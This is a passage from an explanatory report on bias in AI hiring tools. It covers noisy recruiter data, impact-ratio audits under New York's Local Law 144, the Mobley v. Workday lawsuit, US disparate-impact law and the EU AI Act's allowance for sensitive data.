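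However, both models learned to predict the company's hiring decisions, so they would also learn any bias in those decisions. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of employees. The two models' scores appeared to track these better than the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters, but the evidence was noisy.

Exploration changes which applicants the employer learns about, so that later records contain cases the earlier ones lacked. Most of the steering described so far instead makes a model learn a different rule from the same records.

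### Inconsistent recruiters as a source of data

Inconsistent human decisions can produce such cases by accident. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that a model trained on biased decisions can remove the bias only if the decisions were noisy enough, and that otherwise it will reproduce the bias or make it worse.

Suppose a recruiter dislikes a certain college and intends to reject all 1,000 of its applicants, but lets 50 through to interviews on careless days. If the company hires 40% of those 50 and only 25% of its other interviewees, a model trained on interview results can learn that the recruiter was wrong. If the recruiter had rejected all 1,000, the model would have had no such evidence. An earlier version, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), concludes that experts may be a poor source of training data if they are too consistent.

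The model in this example must learn from interview results. If it learned to predict the recruiter's choices instead, the 50 careless decisions would be averaged out as errors. Cowgill tested his theory on résumé screening, and Li and colleagues cite that work as evidence that algorithms may improve hiring decisions.

### What recruiters do with recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models that preferred some racial groups. Norton (2026) reported how closely people can follow such advice under the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, but the participants were not necessarily recruiters, and no one got or lost a job because of their choices. If recruiters behave similarly, a human reviewer is a weak safeguard against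 a biased model.

The same deference could help if the model is fairer than the recruiter. In a field experiment, Mallory Avery and colleagues found that evaluators rated female applicants lower than male ones, and that showing evaluators each applicant's AI score closed the gap. Using AI also narrowed the gender gap in who completed the application, apparently because women expected less bias from it than from a human. They calculate that AI would have reduced the diversity of the employer's candidates only if the tool had been substantially biased against women. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, another field experiment, found that an AI assessment of recorded interviews predicted applicants' later success in the job market much better than human recruiters did.

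These experiments compare decisions with and without AI, so they show that scores can influence people, but not how recruiters respond when steering a model away from a cue changes its recommendations. Recruiters could undo part of the effect. Suppose steering raises the number of women on a shortlist of 100 from 30 to 50, but the recruiter hires men from the list at twice the rate of women. Women's share of hires then rises from 18% to 33%, although they make up half the shortlist.

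### Bias audits and the four-fifths rule

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that rely on certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

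Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 66 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio for women is 22/30, or 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The tool would have had to select 72 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

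Small numbers make the ratio unstable. If a tool selects three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In the example, 215 men and 135 women might score above it, which gives a ratio of 0.84. But if an employer interviews only the top 70, that group might include 50 men and 20 women, for a ratio of 0.53. The published ratio could then look acceptable even though the employer's actual cut-off selects women at about half the rate of men.

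An impact ratio also doesn't show which cue produced it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have one.

| What the model does | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects everyone with a licence | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Ignores the licence and marks down signs that an applicant is a woman | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
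| Ignores the licence, marks down women's colleges and rewards a hobby more common among women | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The first two models have the same ratio, although one uses a job requirement and the other gender. The third has a perfect ratio but penalises women who went to a women's college. A developer who relied only on this ratio could end up with the third model. Lipton and colleagues tested a method that similarly equalised selection rates by rewarding long hair. An auditor would need matched-résumé tests of the licence and of each suspected sign of gender to tell the three models apart.

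The law also does not require ratios for age or disability. An employer that breaks it faces penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

### Mobley v. Workday: the claims and the rulings

The most closely watched American lawsuit over such tools is against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises his allegations. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m.

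Mobley's résumé lists a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and the plaintiffs say this could have signalled his race. Karvonen and Marks used Morehouse as a racial signal and found that several language models responded to it. Their finding makes the plaintiffs' theory plausible, but it is not evidence that Workday's tools respond to it too.

Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software, so the court first had to decide whether the law covers a vendor. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that it can, because federal employment law applies to an employer's agents and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday's tools. She rejected his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact based on race, age and disability to proceed. The ruling matters for steering because the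 vendor usually trains the model.

In May 2025, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The standard at this step is low because the judge asks only whether the allegations are plausible and similar enough to consider together. Chang notes in *Algorithm as Agent* that about 1.1 billion applications passed through Workday's software in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

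In 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that reading, HR Dive reports. In July, she refused to let the company appeal on the point before trial, according to Law360's summary of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

On June 22, she allowed claims under California law and let one plaintiff argue that the tools infer illness from proxies. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood quote the complaint's examples, which include medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. ASE, an employers' association, notes that the alleged proxies include employment gaps. The ruling gives employers a reason to check whether they need to count gaps against applicants, though it does not make doing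 so unlawful.

In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action that also covers race, sex and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

### What the case has established about the software

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far decide which claims may proceed, and for that purpose the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

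Workday describes the three tools at issue. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. It says customers decide whether to switch these features on.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies this and says its tools evaluate qualifications, not protected characteristics. Even if that is true, the tools could still use proxies for those characteristics.

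Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It also says plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

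That last comparison is weak evidence about whether the tools did harm. It relies on reports from people who had joined a lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them, so we would expect rejections in both groups. Employers that switch on AI screening may also differ from others, for instance by receiving more applications. A stronger test would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on.

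Better evidence may exist but be unpublished. Workday has bias-testing data, but a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it, so the company does not have to hand it over.

### US law on choosing cues

Disparate treatment and disparate impact limit a developer's choice of cues in different ways. An employer that counts an applicant's sex against her commits disparate treatment, however well sex predicts performance. A disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, has three steps:

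1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a substantial disparity between groups.
2. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

A fire service could defend its strength test at the second step if the job needs that much strength, but a preference for lacrosse players would be much harder to defend. Steering could matter at the third step, because a steered model that selects equally good employees with a smaller disparity might count as the alternative. Age claims follow a different rule, which lets an employer defend a practice by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

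These laws cover only part of what the proposal is meant to exclude. Using a cue that doesn't predict job performance is generally lawful if it harms no protected group, so it is up to employers to find and remove such cues for their own benefit.

The federal government has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, removed its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025. An executive order that Bloomberg Government dates to April 23, 2025 directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds. But Chang points out that disparate impact remains in the text of Title VII, which neither an executive order nor an agency can repeal. Private plaintiffs can therefore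 still sue, as Mobley did.

States have moved in the other direction. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### When the correction itself uses race or sex

Developers often need to know people's race or sex to correct a model, and the law treats some corrections as discrimination. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate cut-offs for men and women are in theory the most accurate way to equalise selection rates, but they would be very risky in hiring. A court might have to decide whether a model's scoring of a résumé counts as such a test, but an employer would be unwise to assume it does not.

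Steering during training is easier to defend legally, because the finished model can apply one rule to everyone without being given anyone's race or sex. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because few Black candidates had scored high enough. The court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But it also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

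By analogy, a developer who uses data on sex to stop a model from relying on gender is designing the test, while one who reranks applicants after seeing that too few women passed is acting more like New Haven. But a developer who keeps retraining until women's selection rate reaches a target could face the objection that the target determined the result, even though the model never sees an applicant's sex. In 2025, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim, so men whom a corrected model rejects could sue on the same terms as women.

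Li and colleagues cite lower exposure to this legal risk as an advantage of their exploring model, which increases diversity without reserving interviews for any group. The version that doesn't use data on race, ethnicity and gender would be easier to defend.

### The EU's allowance for sensitive data

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and requires their providers to examine training data for bias. It also addresses an obstacle to that work, European data-protection law, which restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Under those restrictions, a developer may lack the labels that methods like group DRO require.

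Article 10 of the Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also control access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not in this restricted category, so a provider can use them under the ordinary data-protection rules. Article 10 does not authorise an employer to choose candidates by ethnic origin.

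The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date these high-risk requirements would take effect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring systems until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed extending the allowance to other kinds of AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

### Testing a steered model in real hiring

None of the field studies described here compares a deployed model with a steered version of itself. The closest comparison is between versions of Li and colleagues' exploring models with and without data on race, ethnicity and gender, but those models ran only on past applications. Amazon edited its résumé tool to ignore certain words but published no results, and Workday's tests are legally privileged.

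An employer could run such a test by randomly assigning applicants to an ordinary or a steered model, but it would need a great many applicants to detect a change in who was hired. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, nearly 40,000 applicants in 15 months produced about 2,100 interviews and 200 hires. With half the applicants assigned to each model, the employer could measure a difference in women's share of interviews to within about 4 percentage points, and in their share of hires to within about 13 points. Few employers are large enough to get more precise estimates alone, but a vendor could combine results from many customers.
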